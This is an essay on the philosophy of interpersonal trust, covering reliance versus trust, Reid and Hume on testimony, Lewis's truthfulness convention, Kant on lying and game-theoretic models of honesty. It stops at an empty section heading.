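# Interpersonal trust as a basis for social life, and whether it extends to artificial agents

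## What trust is and how it differs from reliance

Trust is an attitude people take towards others whom they depend on and cannot fully control. It lets people work together, exchange goods and learn from what others tell them, but it also exposes them to harm when those others fail them. Psychologists, sociologists and economists have long studied trust, but moral philosophers came to it late. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier searched philosophy from Plato onwards for a general account of the morality of trust and found little more than hints. Much later philosophical work starts from her paper.

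A visitor to a strange city asks a passer-by the way to the market, buys a roll there and eats it, and takes a taxi to an appointment. Within an hour she has depended on strangers for her time, health and safety, probably without giving it a thought. Some of what she depends on is plainly not a matter of trust, such as the street signs, the weather and the taxi's brakes. She also depends on facts about people that she could treat in much the same way, such as the baker's wish to sell rolls tomorrow and the driver's wish to keep his licence. But she counts on the passer-by to give her honest directions, and to admit it if he does not know the way, and here she seems to expect something of *him*. Baier writes, "We can still rely where we no longer trust," and gives the example of a shop where someone has poisoned the food on the shelves. Customers may have no choice but to go on buying there,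 and they may count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off.

Richard Holton's *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994) describes relying on something as planning on its happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* infers that one can rely on an event while doubting that it will occur. For example, a visitor may suspect that a taxi will be late and still take it because nothing else will get her there. Trust can therefore be a kind of reliance without requiring certainty.

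Trust usually relates a trustor, a trustee and a task, as when A trusts B to do X. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after one's daughter. The philosopher Paul Faulkner questions whether this three-part form is the basic one, since infants trust their mothers with no task in mind. The form still fits trust between strangers well, since a visitor can trust a driver to drive without having a view about the rest of his life.

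Trusting someone to do X usually involves three conditions. The trustor must accept some vulnerability to the trustee, expect the trustee to be competent at X, and expect the trustee to be willing to do it. Accepting vulnerability limits how much the trustor can check on the trustee. Someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home, and then secretly follows the friend's car, has stopped trusting the friend. Buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car seems compatible with trust, though, and nobody has said exactly which precautions trust allows. Competence can include moral skill, such as knowing what honesty requires in an awkward case. Most of the philosophical disagreement about willingness concerns why the trustee should be willing and whether the reason matters.

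Trust is an attitude of the trustor, while trustworthiness is the trustee's property of deserving trust. Either can exist without the other, as when people trust a fraud or wrongly suspect an honest person. Trustworthiness also differs from reliability. An unreliable person is not automatically untrustworthy, as Metapsychology's review of Katherine Hawley's *How To Be Trustworthy* notes, because circumstances alone can make someone unreliable, whereas untrustworthiness is a fault.

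### The betrayal test

According to Baier, trust differs from mere reliance in that a failure can let down or betray the person who trusts, not just disappoint them. Immanuel Kant's habits were reportedly so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. The same is true of an alarm clock that fails to ring.

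Ordinary speech blurs the difference, since people talk of trusting the ice to hold or the car to start. Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, calls this the predictive sense of the word, which combines reliance with a belief that things will turn out well. People can trust other people in this sense too. An employee who has forgotten his keys may "trust" that a colleague will be there to let him in because she always comes in early, but he could hardly accuse her of betrayal if she came in late one day. Kirton (2018), in *Matters of Interpersonal Trust*, draws the same distinction between trusting *that* someone will do a thing and trusting *her* to do it, and argues that much of what rational-choice theorists have written about trust is true only of the first.

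The test is whether feeling betrayed would be a *fitting* response, since people also have feelings that do not fit. A man who rages at his alarm clock has not thereby trusted it. A trustee can also betray trust while completing the task. Hinchman, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, imagines a trustee who does exactly what the trustor wanted, but only because someone forced her to. She has betrayed the trust without disappointing it. Therapeutic trust, as philosophers call it, is an awkward case. Parents sometimes lend teenagers the family car while half expecting them to abuse the privilege, in the hope that being trusted will make them more responsible. If the car comes back dented, the parents will probably be disappointed rather than betrayed. This form of trust is unusual, and one can set it aside without much loss. In its central sense, to trust is to rely on another while accepting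 vulnerability to them, in a way that makes feeling betrayed, and not only disappointed, a fitting response if they fail.

### What trust adds to reliance

That definition marks a difference but doesn't explain why betrayal fits one case and not the other. Some theorists set this question aside and hold that we trust people whenever we judge the risk of relying on them to be low. But this makes trustworthiness something like creditworthiness, which, as Kirton observes, is only the conclusion of a risk assessment. A bank that misjudges a borrower loses money, but its mistaken forecast alone doesn't mean anyone has betrayed it. Most philosophers therefore look for a further condition, and they have proposed several.

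Russell Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) bases trust on a particular kind of self-interest. On his account, I trust you because I think you value the continuation of our relationship and so have your own reason to take my interests into account. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes his book as saying that "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests." This explains many dealings between people who know little about each other except what each stands to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them near him as objects of his sexual daydreams. He values the relationship and serves most of their interests, so he is trustworthy on Hardin's account, but the women would disagree if they knew his motive. Hardin seems to have described a reason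 to expect good treatment, which is less than a reason to trust. His account also doesn't easily fit the taxi driver, who has no continuing relationship with the visitor to protect, although he may care about his reputation.

According to Baier, trust is reliance on another person's goodwill towards oneself, rather than on their habits, fear or greed. This explains betrayal, in which someone shows that they lacked the goodwill I was counting on. Holton objected that a confidence trickster also relies on his victim's goodwill, since she would not hand over the money without it, yet he does not trust her. Reliance on goodwill is therefore not enough for trust. Zac Cogley proposes that the trustor must also believe that the other person owes them goodwill, which no trickster believes of his victim.

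It is harder to settle whether trust requires goodwill. Soldiers who surrender under a white flag trust the enemy not to shoot, and Holton thinks the word "goodwill" would become empty if it covered an enemy who grudgingly holds fire because he believes shooting would be wrong. Kirton replies that respect for a fellow human being is enough to count as goodwill. That may be right, but Karen Jones, who once defended a goodwill theory, gave it up partly because "goodwill" in so broad a sense means only that the trustee has some positive motive. The visitor's trust in the passer-by raises a milder form of the same difficulty. The passer-by need not like the visitor, and if "goodwill" means only that he is disposed to treat her decently, the word explains little.

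Holton locates what trust adds to reliance in the trustor rather than the trustee. When we trust someone, we rely on them from the "participant stance". We treat them as a person responsible for their actions, towards whom resentment and gratitude make sense, and we are ready to feel betrayed. The trickster lacks this readiness; if the victim keeps her money, he is only frustrated. But the stance is too common to distinguish trust from reliance. In Hawley's example, a man comes to rely on his partner to cook dinner every night. He treats her as a responsible person throughout, yet he may know that she does not want dinner to become a matter of trust between them, and then he has no grounds for feeling betrayed when she stops. Margaret Urban Walker develops Holton's idea in a way that helps with this case. On her view, the trustor expects the trustee to act as they *should*, which goes beyond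 predicting that they will. This leaves open when such an expectation is appropriate.

Hawley answers it with her own theory in *Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* (2014). To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet that commitment. Suppose a colleague regularly misjudges quantities and brings too much lunch to work, and I get used to eating the leftovers. If one day there are none, I go hungry but have no grounds for complaint. Now suppose that we enjoy eating together, and that my colleague tells me the plan for tomorrow's lunch and I say how much I look forward to it. If no lunch appears, my colleague seems to owe me an apology. Commitments in Hawley's sense can be tacit, trivial or even unwelcome, and they can come with a role, as the taxi driver's do. The trustee's motive does not matter, as long as they meet the commitment.

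In a later paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kirton objects that people sometimes trust others to act *against* their commitments. An enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk trusted his navy rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, because the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The rescuers kept to their duty, and the sailor, who nearly drowned, felt betrayed. Hawley might reply that the rescuers had a second commitment, to help whoever was in most danger. She can say this because her notion of commitment is so broad, but the broader it becomes, the less we can use it to judge in advance when trust is appropriate.

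All four theories assume that trust involves reliance, which raises a further problem. Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, describes Ethel, who needs someone to water her plants while she is on holiday. Alice offers, and Ethel has every confidence in her, but gives the job to Alistair because he has been having a bad time and needs a reason to leave the house. Hawley's wording implies that Ethel distrusts Alice, since she believes in Alice's commitment but does not rely on it. That is clearly wrong. Tallant proposes that trust requires only that one *would* count on the person if one called on them, and that distrust requires holding back because of doubts about them. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* goes further and questions why trust should involve reliance at all, since practical reasons can move us to rely on someone but cannot in the same way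 move us to trust them. If the visitor is in a hurry, that is a reason to rely on the first taxi in the rank, but not to trust its driver. These are real difficulties for the analysis of trust as reliance with something added, but they do not undermine the betrayal test, which philosophers accept far more widely than any theory of what explains it.

### Deception, error and harm without falsehood

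The passer-by can fail the visitor in several ways, which call for different responses. He deceives her if he intentionally causes her to hold a false belief. The plainest way is to lie, by saying that the market is to the right when he knows it is to the left. He can also deceive her without lying. He might say truthfully, "There's a market just round the corner", knowing that it is shut all day but wanting her to think it is open. Or she might misread a wave of his hand and set off the wrong way, and he might keep quiet because he wants her to get lost.

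If a man directs a visitor to the market without knowing that it moved last week, he says something false but does not deceive her. Jones argues against Holton that feeling betrayed is the wrong reaction to an accidental failure. But an honest speaker may still be at fault. If the man is guessing but sounds certain, he fails the visitor, who also trusted him to tell her if he was unsure.

Trust can also fail when nobody has said anything false or made a mistake about the facts. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. He minded the child as the parents wanted, and he meant well by painting. Baier judges that he acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, "however great his good will," because he took charge of more than the parents had left in his care. Trustees generally have some discretion, and trustors count on them to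 notice the cues that show where it ends. A person or an artificial agent can therefore be truthful and still break trust through their actions, including through side effects they did not aim for.

### Known persons, strangers and the psychologists' measure

The visitor has no record to go on for anyone she meets. Trust in a known person can draw on years of kept and broken promises, but psychologists attribute part of our trust in strangers to a trait of the trustor. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, call this trait the propensity to trust and predict that it matters most before any information about the other party is available. An earlier questionnaire by the psychologist Julian Rotter measures something similar by asking people how far they agree with statements such as that it is wise to be cautious with strangers until they have shown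 themselves trustworthy. This trait is generalised trust, an expectation about people at large that a person carries from one encounter to the next.

Scholars disagree about whether all of it counts as trust. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whom Mayer and colleagues follow on this point, reserved "trust" for cases in which a person sees a risk and chooses to take it. Someone who leaves the house unarmed every morning without ever having considered the alternative has what he called confidence. By that standard, much of the visitor's morning involves no trust. Baier, by contrast, allows for unconscious trust, which people notice as they notice air, "only when it becomes scarce or polluted." Her usage seems better for dealings between strangers. If the visitor finds that the passer-by sent her the wrong way for his own amusement, she will feel wronged, and that reaction is appropriate whether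 or not she had considered the risk beforehand.

Mayer and colleagues reduced the many factors that earlier research had linked to trust in a particular party to three perceived qualities of the trustee. Ability is skill in a specific domain, so a manager may trust an analyst with the figures but not with an important client. Benevolence is how much the trustee seems to want to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit motive. This makes it close to Baier's goodwill and further from Hardin's encapsulated interest. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable, so most customers of a firm that consistently pursues profit at all costs would not credit it with integrity. Mayer and colleagues note that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* explains a speaker's credibility by three very similar qualities.

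The qualities can vary independently. A junior colleague may hesitate to confess a mistake to a potential mentor who is expert and honest but has shown no particular care for her. Mayer and colleagues expect judgements of integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when there has been little chance to observe benevolence. Wider use of the model is limited in two ways. It concerns how trustworthy someone *seems*, so a fraud can score highly. Mayer and colleagues also designed it for two identifiable parties in an organisation, where the trustor perceives the trustee as acting with a will of its own, so applying it to a machine assumes something that philosophers contest.

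Two disputes start from these distinctions. The first is about what sustains cooperation between people. One view is that social life rests on a presumption of honesty, meaning that we expect others not to deceive us unless something gives us cause for doubt. The rival view is that cooperation depends mainly on incentives, checks and institutions. The fact that people cooperate cannot settle this dispute because, as Mayer and colleagues point out, an employee may work smoothly with a colleague he does not trust if a powerful manager would punish any harm the colleague does him. The second dispute is about whether people can trust machines and other artificial agents, which may feel nothing, or can only rely on them.

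## The view that social life rests on an expectation of honesty

When a visitor asks a passer-by the way to the market, she believes his answer before she knows anything about him. Defenders of the presumption of honesty think that teaching, trade and law depend on this kind of belief. Their arguments come from psychology, ethics and the theory of language, and some support stronger conclusions than others.

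### Belief that comes before evidence

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued for this view in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*. He began by asking why we expect people to keep using the same words for the same things, when experience covers only the past and speakers are free to change their usage. The reason cannot be a promise, he argued, because nobody has made one, and a promise would reassure us only if we already assumed that the speaker meant it honestly. Reid remarks that no sensible person takes "a man's own word for his honesty."

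Reid concluded that nature has given human beings two principles that match each other. The principle of veracity is a propensity to speak the truth. He thought even great liars speak the truth a hundred times for every lie, because people naturally do so unless something stops them. He compared lying to taking medicine, which people do only for the sake of something else. The principle of credulity is a disposition to believe what others tell us. Reid chose the word "credulity", which now suggests gullibility, for want of a better one.

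To show that we need credulity, Reid imagined a hearer whose mind was evenly balanced between belief and disbelief. Such a hearer would give a statement no more authority than a dream, which may be true but which nobody believes merely because he dreamed it. He would have to examine every statement before believing it, and most people could not find reasons to believe "the thousandth part" of what they hear. Children would be worst off because they have the least experience for judging speakers. They would believe nothing and so could learn nothing, including what they need to know to start judging speakers. Reid also argued that if belief in testimony came from reasoning and experience, it would grow along with them, and the oldest and shrewdest people would be the most credulous. In fact credulity is strongest in childhood, and experience restrains it.

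This is a good argument against David Hume's view that we believe testimony because we have found it reliable, at least as an account of how belief begins. It does not settle how much adults should check what they are told. Reid himself says that adults learn to suspect some testimony, and that the number, character and disinterestedness of witnesses can support it far more strongly than its natural authority does. His claim about speakers is weaker than his claim about hearers. He says that children invariably tell the truth until moral or prudential considerations can influence them, and few parents would agree. But the argument about learning requires only that adults tell children the truth often enough for believing to teach them more than it misleads them.

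The Danish philosopher and theologian Knud Ejler Løgstrup extended the thought from children to adults. In *The Ethical Demand* (1956) he claimed that people normally meet one another, strangers included, with "natural trust", and that it takes special circumstances to make us distrust a stranger in advance. He had lived through such circumstances during the Nazi occupation of Denmark. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Beyond the Ethical Demand* points out that he meant more than the trust a motorist has little choice but to place in other drivers. For him, a person who trusts lays herself open by putting something of her life into another person's hands, and she expects that person to respond to her having done so. Children do this without reservation because they have not yet learnt the conventions adults use to hold part of themselves back.

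The Danish writer Henrik Stangerup objected that we normally meet one another with distrust, and that trust comes afterwards, through love or friendship. Løgstrup answered that they disagreed about more than which comes first. Stern (2017), in *'Trust is Basic'*, distinguishes four things Løgstrup might have meant by calling trust basic: that people start out in life trusting; that trust is the justified default because our practices could not go on without it; that trust is good in itself while distrust is only a lack of it; or that human life needs trust to go properly, whatever the social arrangements, and does not need distrust in the same way. Stern thinks the last two come closest to Løgstrup's position, though they build on the first two.

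That reading protects Løgstrup from Stangerup's objection, but it also makes his claim hard to test. A village full of suspicious people would not refute him, since he could always reply that their lives were going badly. The claim about our practices is more useful for explaining cooperation, because we can ask how much honesty a particular practice requires. Language is the obvious one to try.

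### A language as a convention of truthfulness and trust

The American philosopher David Lewis asked in *Languages and Language* (1975) what connects a language with the people who speak it. In the abstract, a language is just a pairing of sentences with meanings, and nobody uses most of the endless possible pairings, such as one exactly like English except that "one" means two and "two" means one. Lewis answered that a population uses a language when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. People are truthful in a language when they "try never to utter" sentences that are not true in it, a definition quoted in *Lewis on languages and language* (2009). They are trusting in it when they believe what they hear, interpreted according to the meanings that language gives its sentences.

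A convention, for Lewis, is a regularity in what people do or believe that meets six conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to language. In rough form they are:

1. Everyone in the population conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone believes that the others conform.
3. That belief gives everyone a good and decisive reason to conform as well.
4. Everyone would rather that all conform than that all but one do.
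5. There is an alternative regularity to which people would have had the same sort of reason to conform, if the others had.
6. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Lewis tolerated a few exceptions to "everyone".

A game adapted from Amadae (2018), *Game theory, cheap talk and post‐truth politics*, can illustrate the conditions. Two guards take turns as lookout on a hill. The lookout sees whether one or two attackers are coming and shouts "one" or "two" to the guard below, who cannot see them and must prepare for one or two. Suppose that each guard gains 1 if the preparation matches the number of attackers and loses 1 if it does not, and that one attacker is as likely as two. Their average payoffs are then as follows.

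| What the lookout does | Guard below takes the words in their English sense | Guard below takes them in the swapped sense | Guard below ignores them and always prepares for the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shouts what is true in English | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shouts what is true in the swapped language | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always shouts the same word | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the guards have come to use English. Each shouts the true word when he is on the hill and believes the shout when he is below, and after a few days each expects the same of the other. This expectation gives the lookout a decisive reason to shout the true word, because anything else would lower his payoff to 0 or −1. It gives the guard below evidence, which is a reason for belief. If his partner shouts "two" only when there are two, then the shout shows that there are two. (Lewis's earlier book *Convention* dealt only with action,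 so he had to loosen its definition to include reasons for belief.) Neither guard wants anyone to depart from the practice, since both would suffer. The swapped language would have served them equally well, so it makes sense to call their practice a convention. If each can see the other's situation, all of this is common knowledge between them.

The guards need not be good men or have agreed on anything. The bottom row of the table shows what honesty contributes. If the lookout shouts the same word whatever he sees, his partner does no better by listening than by ignoring him. If everyone spoke without regard to the facts, hearers would have no reason to listen, and language would be useless for informing anyone.

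Philosophers have questioned several details of Lewis's account. Tyler Burge objected that speakers need not know that their language has alternatives, since an isolated people might speak a language while believing it was the only possible one. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame distinguish the platitude that our words could have had other meanings from the much more contentious claim that their meanings derive from what speakers mutually know. Schwarz, in *Trust and Dyadic Conventions*, suspects that the trust condition is mostly redundant, since anyone in a convention of truthfulness already expects others to say "it's raining" only when they believe that it is. These objections do not affect the point about the bottom row, but "trust" here means less than it usually does. The guard below believes the shout because it is good evidence, much as he might believe a weathervane,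 and Lewis's six conditions do not require him to be ready to feel betrayed.

### Why believing people is cheap

The communication researcher Timothy Levine defends the presumption of honesty as useful to the hearer. *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* holds that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and that they believe others unless something triggers suspicion. Possible triggers include an apparent motive for lying, a story that conflicts with known facts, and a warning from a third party. Without a trigger, it does not occur to hearers to ask whether a statement is honest. Levine at first thought this readiness to believe came from flawed or lazy thinking, and planned to call his theory "Truth Bias Theory". He later came to think it was adaptive and changed "bias" to "default".

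One of Levine's reasons is that the default makes communication efficient. In *When to believe lies*, he writes that without it people would have to assess every piece of information that reached them, and would "bog down in uncertainty." The visitor would need a second opinion on the passer-by's directions, and then a way to check that opinion. This is Reid's worry about the thousandth part, expressed in terms of the effort that checking would take.

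His other reason is that most communication is honest, so a hearer who believes people will usually be right. In a formula Levine describes in *Deception and Deception Detection*, a hearer's overall accuracy is her accuracy with truths multiplied by the proportion of statements that are honest, plus her accuracy with lies multiplied by the proportion that are lies. Suppose that 90 of every 100 statements are honest. Someone who believes all of them gets every truth right and every lie wrong, so she is right 90 times. Someone who judges each speaker by his manner, and is right 54% of the time with both truths and lies (54% is about the average in lie-detection experiments), is right 54 times, with much more effort. Someone who disbelieves every statement is right 10 times.

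These figures give every mistake equal weight, but being lied to about a second-hand car can do more harm than many needless doubts. In the example, believing everything is better than ignoring everything only if the harm from the average lie is less than nine times the benefit from the average truth. A hearer should therefore do better by believing people unless they have a motive to lie than by believing everyone, and this is the kind of default that Levine describes.

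A more serious limitation is that the calculation assumes a population that is already honest. It explains why believing such people is beneficial, but not why they tell the truth. Levine answers that in most situations people have no reason not to, and says that his own interests, as a writer explaining his theory, are "served well by being honest." Someone who thinks cooperation rests on incentives could fully agree with this answer.

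### What a lie damages

In 1797 the writer Benjamin Constant attacked a "German philosopher" for holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who is pursuing our friend and asks whether the friend is hiding in our house. Constant argued that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. In his view, we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant, in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), accepted that this was his view and defended it, also by appeal to society. He argued that a lie always injures humanity in general, even when it injures no one in particular. Lying to the murderer does not wrong him, because he is forcing the speaker to answer, but it wrongs humanity because the liar does what he can to bring it about "that declarations in general find no credit."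 Rights founded on contract would then lose their force, since people make contracts by declaring things to one another.

Kant's argument is hard to believe as a prediction about what one lie would do. A lie told to a murderer does little to make people trust everyone else's statements less. Reid had already explained that lies are comparatively few, so they weaken the authority of testimony without destroying it. The argument looks better if its target is a general *right* to lie. If people were entitled to lie whenever they thought it kind, a hearer would have to know what each speaker considered kind before relying on anything they said. The University of Oslo's *Kant and the supposed right to lie* mentions both versions in summarising Kant's claim that lying, or a right to lie, would undermine contractual rights.

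But this argument counts only against a broad right to lie. If everyone knew that people may lie to would-be murderers, murderers would find it harder to get reliable information, and contracts would be as safe as before. Kant insists that "even the least exception" would make the laws of contract uncertain and useless, but nothing about social life seems to support this claim. In other works he did not base the duty on its social benefits. Timmermann (2025), in *Introduction*, quotes a passage of the *Metaphysics of Morals* in which Kant says that the harm a lie does to others proves only a duty of benevolence. There he treats truthfulness as a duty that a person owes to himself. That may be a better foundation for an absolute duty, but it is a different argument from the one about credibility.

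Samuel Johnson began from much the same premise about society and reached a more moderate conclusion. He told Boswell that people should put up with the occasional inconveniences of honesty for the sake of "a full security by mutual faith." But they may mislead a murderer about which way a man has gone, because they have a previous obligation not to betray the man. As Timmermann notes, Johnson does not explain what this obligation is. Still, the argument from mutual faith can support a strong presumption of honesty with some exceptions, but not much more.

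The philosopher Sissela Bok defended a view of this kind in *Lying: Moral Choice in Public and Private Life* (1978). Her principle of veracity gives lies an initial negative weight, so a truthful statement is preferable to a lie unless special considerations apply, and the liar owes an explanation. Bok argues that if people could not count on any truthfulness, they would ignore a warning that a well was poisoned, or a plea for help after an accident, unless they could confirm it themselves. She allows lies in extreme cases such as the murderer's, but wants liars to ask whether their excuse would satisfy reasonable people, including those who have to live with the deception, because liars tend to give their own good intentions too much weight and overlook the harm they do.

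Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* opens with Bok's remark that trust is the atmosphere in which whatever matters to human beings thrives, and Baier develops this by comparing trust to air. One smoking chimney makes no detectable difference to the air a city shares, but the city can choke if every household has one. This is probably the best way to save what is right in Kant's argument, since it explains how a lie can contribute to a serious common harm while doing almost none by itself. Cities can tolerate some smoke, though, so the comparison supports keeping lies rare but gives no reason to think that even a few would be unsafe.

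White lies show this, because they are common where trust is high. People praise a friend's bad cooking and pretend to like their aunt's presents, and they go on confiding in both. If every lie reduced trust, families should be among the least trusting groups. Defenders can reply that many polite falsehoods deceive nobody. A host who says "you're not disturbing me at all" is using a formula, and his guest usually knows it, so Lewis could say that the convention of truthfulness covers only serious statements. This reply does not work for the aunt's presents, since she is meant to believe what she hears.

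Trust usually concerns particular matters. The aunt may care more about her nephew's kindness than about his opinion of the scarf, and still trust him, if he is a doctor, to tell her the truth about a lump in her neck. If he lied about the lump to spare her feelings, she could rightly feel betrayed. Bok is less forgiving of white lies. She argues that people who tell them judge each one singly and fail to see how they add up. Her examples include inflated letters of recommendation. Once most teachers call most students "outstanding", an honest teacher who writes "good" harms his student, and readers learn very little from "outstanding". This damage is real, but it affects one kind of statement, and an employer who skims such letters may still have full confidence in what his colleagues tell him.

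### When honesty does not pay

Unlike the two guards, many speakers have a motive to lie. Amadae takes an example from the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, in which an employer wants to give a demanding job to a highly skilled candidate and a simpler job to a less skilled one. The candidate prefers the demanding job whatever her skill, because it pays better and she expects to get by. A skilled candidate will truthfully say that she is skilled, but an unskilled one has the same incentive to say so, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. Game theorists call this "cheap talk", because it takes no effort to produce, commits the speaker to nothing and cannot be checked. A vague claim may still persuade the employer to give the candidate the benefit of the doubt. Otherwise she needs evidence that is harder to produce, such as a qualification. Lewis's third condition fails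 here, because knowing that other people are truthful and trusting gives the unskilled candidate no decisive reason to be truthful herself, and makes lying more attractive.

Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Conventions*, turns this into a general objection. A speaker who will be believed may do better by saying something false, so perhaps people are often truthful because they fear social sanctions. Language use would then be more like a prisoner's dilemma in which the community punishes those who defect than like the guards' game. In Amadae's version of the dilemma, two players get 50 each if both cooperate and 25 each if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. A promise to cooperate does not help, because a player who meant to defect would make the same promise.

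Lewis had considered a similar objection. He agreed that truthfulness among decent people is a social contract, but thought it could be "a social contract and a convention as well," in a passage quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Philosophy 190* (2014). One way to understand his reply is to distinguish speaking the shared language from telling the truth when a lie would benefit the speaker. The fact that everyone around him speaks English is enough to explain why he says "two" for two rather than use the swapped language. But to keep him truthful when he would gain by lying, the convention needs help from conscience or the fear of being caught. The objection is therefore partly right. Self-interest can sustain Lewis's convention among people who care nothing for one another, and who by the betrayal test merely rely on one another, but only where their interests coincide.

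Defenders of this view who think honesty is more than a by-product of interests can draw on the philosopher John Searle, whose account Amadae prefers to Lewis's. According to Searle, a liar can pass off a false statement as true only because the conventions of language presume that people use words truthfully. Asserting something commits the speaker to its truth. This explains why a profitable lie is still a fault in the speaker, which a calculation of payoffs does not. But it does not explain what makes people honour the commitment. Listeners may still need to check what they are told, just as shopkeepers check banknotes even though forgery depends on there being genuine ones.

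Reid would reply that people are not usually honest for such reasons. When he examined his own speech, he found that on ordinary occasions no motive, moral or political, led him to tell the truth. The passer-by fits this description, since he gains nothing by directing the visitor correctly, will never see her again, and probably does not think of lying to her. But he would gain nothing by lying either, so his honesty is no evidence against the view that people follow their interests. Better evidence would be honesty in cases where a lie would benefit the speaker and never be discovered. Reid admitted that some temptations are too strong for natural truthfulness when it is "unaided by principles of honor or virtue," and those who emphasize incentives would want to add punishment to these supports.

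## The view that incentives, checks and institutions sustain cooperation

Defenders of the rival view hold that people tell the truth and keep agreements mainly because they would not gain by cheating or because someone would probably catch them. They see our belief in one another's honesty as a result of this behaviour, not its cause. On this view, the visitor believes the passer-by because she has learnt that people giving directions seldom have anything to gain by lying.

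### Hume on testimony and promises

In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume argued that we believe witnesses because of past experience, just as we expect better weather in June than in December because past years have gone that way. Nothing about a statement guarantees in advance that it fits the facts, but we have found that statements usually do. We have also found that people have fairly good memories, are commonly inclined to tell the truth, and feel ashamed when caught in a lie. Without this experience, Hume wrote, we would "never repose the least confidence in human testimony."

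This makes belief a matter of degree. We become suspicious when witnesses contradict one another, have a doubtful character, stand to gain from what they say, or insist on it too forcefully. Hume gives the example of village gossip about marriages. If two young people of equal rank meet twice, the whole neighbourhood pairs them off, but sensible people wait for better evidence, knowing that people enjoy spreading such news. He thought testimony deserves full confidence only when, among other things, the witnesses have a reputation to lose and the events were so public that a lie would certainly be exposed.

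Hume and Reid agreed that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth, but disagreed about why hearers believe them. A follower of Hume can accept Reid's point that children begin by believing what they are told, and add that adults continue to believe others because what they said before has proved true, and stop when it has proved false.

Hume gave self-interest a larger part in his account of promises, *Of the obligation of promises* (1740). He imagined two farmers who feel no kindness for each other and whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by harvesting each field together, but whoever helped first could not count on the other's gratitude, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. Hume thought it hopeless to cure people of selfishness. Instead, they invented a form of words, "I promise", by which a speaker accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he breaks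 his word. The second farmer now helps because he will need help again. Self-interest is the first reason to keep promises, and education and a sense of the public interest later add a moral obligation. Hume made an exception for friends, who do each other favours without any such security.

### When honesty pays

Whether Hume's penalty is enough depends on how much the second farmer cares about future harvests. A simple trust game, which economists also run as an experiment with real money, makes this precise. A sender gives a receiver 10, which is tripled to 30. The receiver can return 15 and keep 15, which leaves the sender 5 better off. If he keeps all 30 instead, she loses her 10 and never deals with him again.

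Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the value to the receiver of getting 1 in the next round rather than now. If δ is 0.8, he values 15 in the next round as much as 12 today. Call the total value of being honest in every round V. After the first payment of 15 he faces the same series of payments again, one round later, so V = 15 + δV, which gives V = 15/(1 − δ). If he cheats, he gets 30 and nothing afterwards. Honesty therefore pays at least as well as cheating when

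15/(1 − δ) ≥ 30, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

| Value of the next round (δ) | Returning 15 every round | Keeping 30 once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18.75 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 75 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 150 | 30 |

δ reflects both the receiver's patience and the chance that there will be another round. A perfectly patient receiver who sees a 60% chance of each further round has a δ of 0.6, and he does better by being honest whatever his character. A sender who knows this can expect the money back without thinking well of him. By the betrayal test, she only relies on him.

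The result also depends on the rounds being of similar size. Suppose that after many honest rounds the sender risks 100, which becomes 300. Keeping everything now gains the receiver an extra 150, while future dealings on the old scale are worth 15δ/(1 − δ) to him. He does better by staying honest only if δ is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Swindlers exploit this by building up confidence with small sums before taking a large one.

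If the two meet only once, δ is 0 and the receiver compares 15 with 30. A sender who expects the receiver to act in his own interest sends nothing, and both miss the gains from cooperating. The same happens in a long relationship if both know which round is the last. If it is round ten, the receiver would keep the 30 in that round, so the sender will send nothing then. The receiver therefore has nothing to lose by cheating in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Anonymity also removes the penalty for cheating. If the receiver meets a new sender each round and none of them can discover his past, he gets 30 a round by cheating and 15 by being honest.

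Gossip can restore the incentive among strangers. Suppose that each time the receiver cheats, there is a probability p that all later senders hear of it and refuse to deal with him. Cheating gains him 15 now and puts 15δ/(1 − δ) at risk, so he does at least as well by being honest when p is at least (1 − δ)/δ. If δ is 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of exposure is enough. A court can do the same for people who meet only once. If it makes cheats pay 30 half the time, cheating brings in 15 on average, the same as honesty, and any heavier penalty makes cheating the worse choice. *Contracts Without Government* describes a "standard account" of the state that follows this reasoning. On that account, endless dealings between the same parties would sustain contracts without a government, but real dealings are rarely endless, so the state can be useful in enforcing them.

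The calculation shows that honesty can be profitable, but not that people will cooperate, because incentives sustain cooperation only among people who expect one another to respond to them. A sender who is convinced that the receiver will cheat sends nothing, even if the receiver's δ is 0.9, so the receiver never gets the chance to prove her wrong.

### Law, contract and reputation

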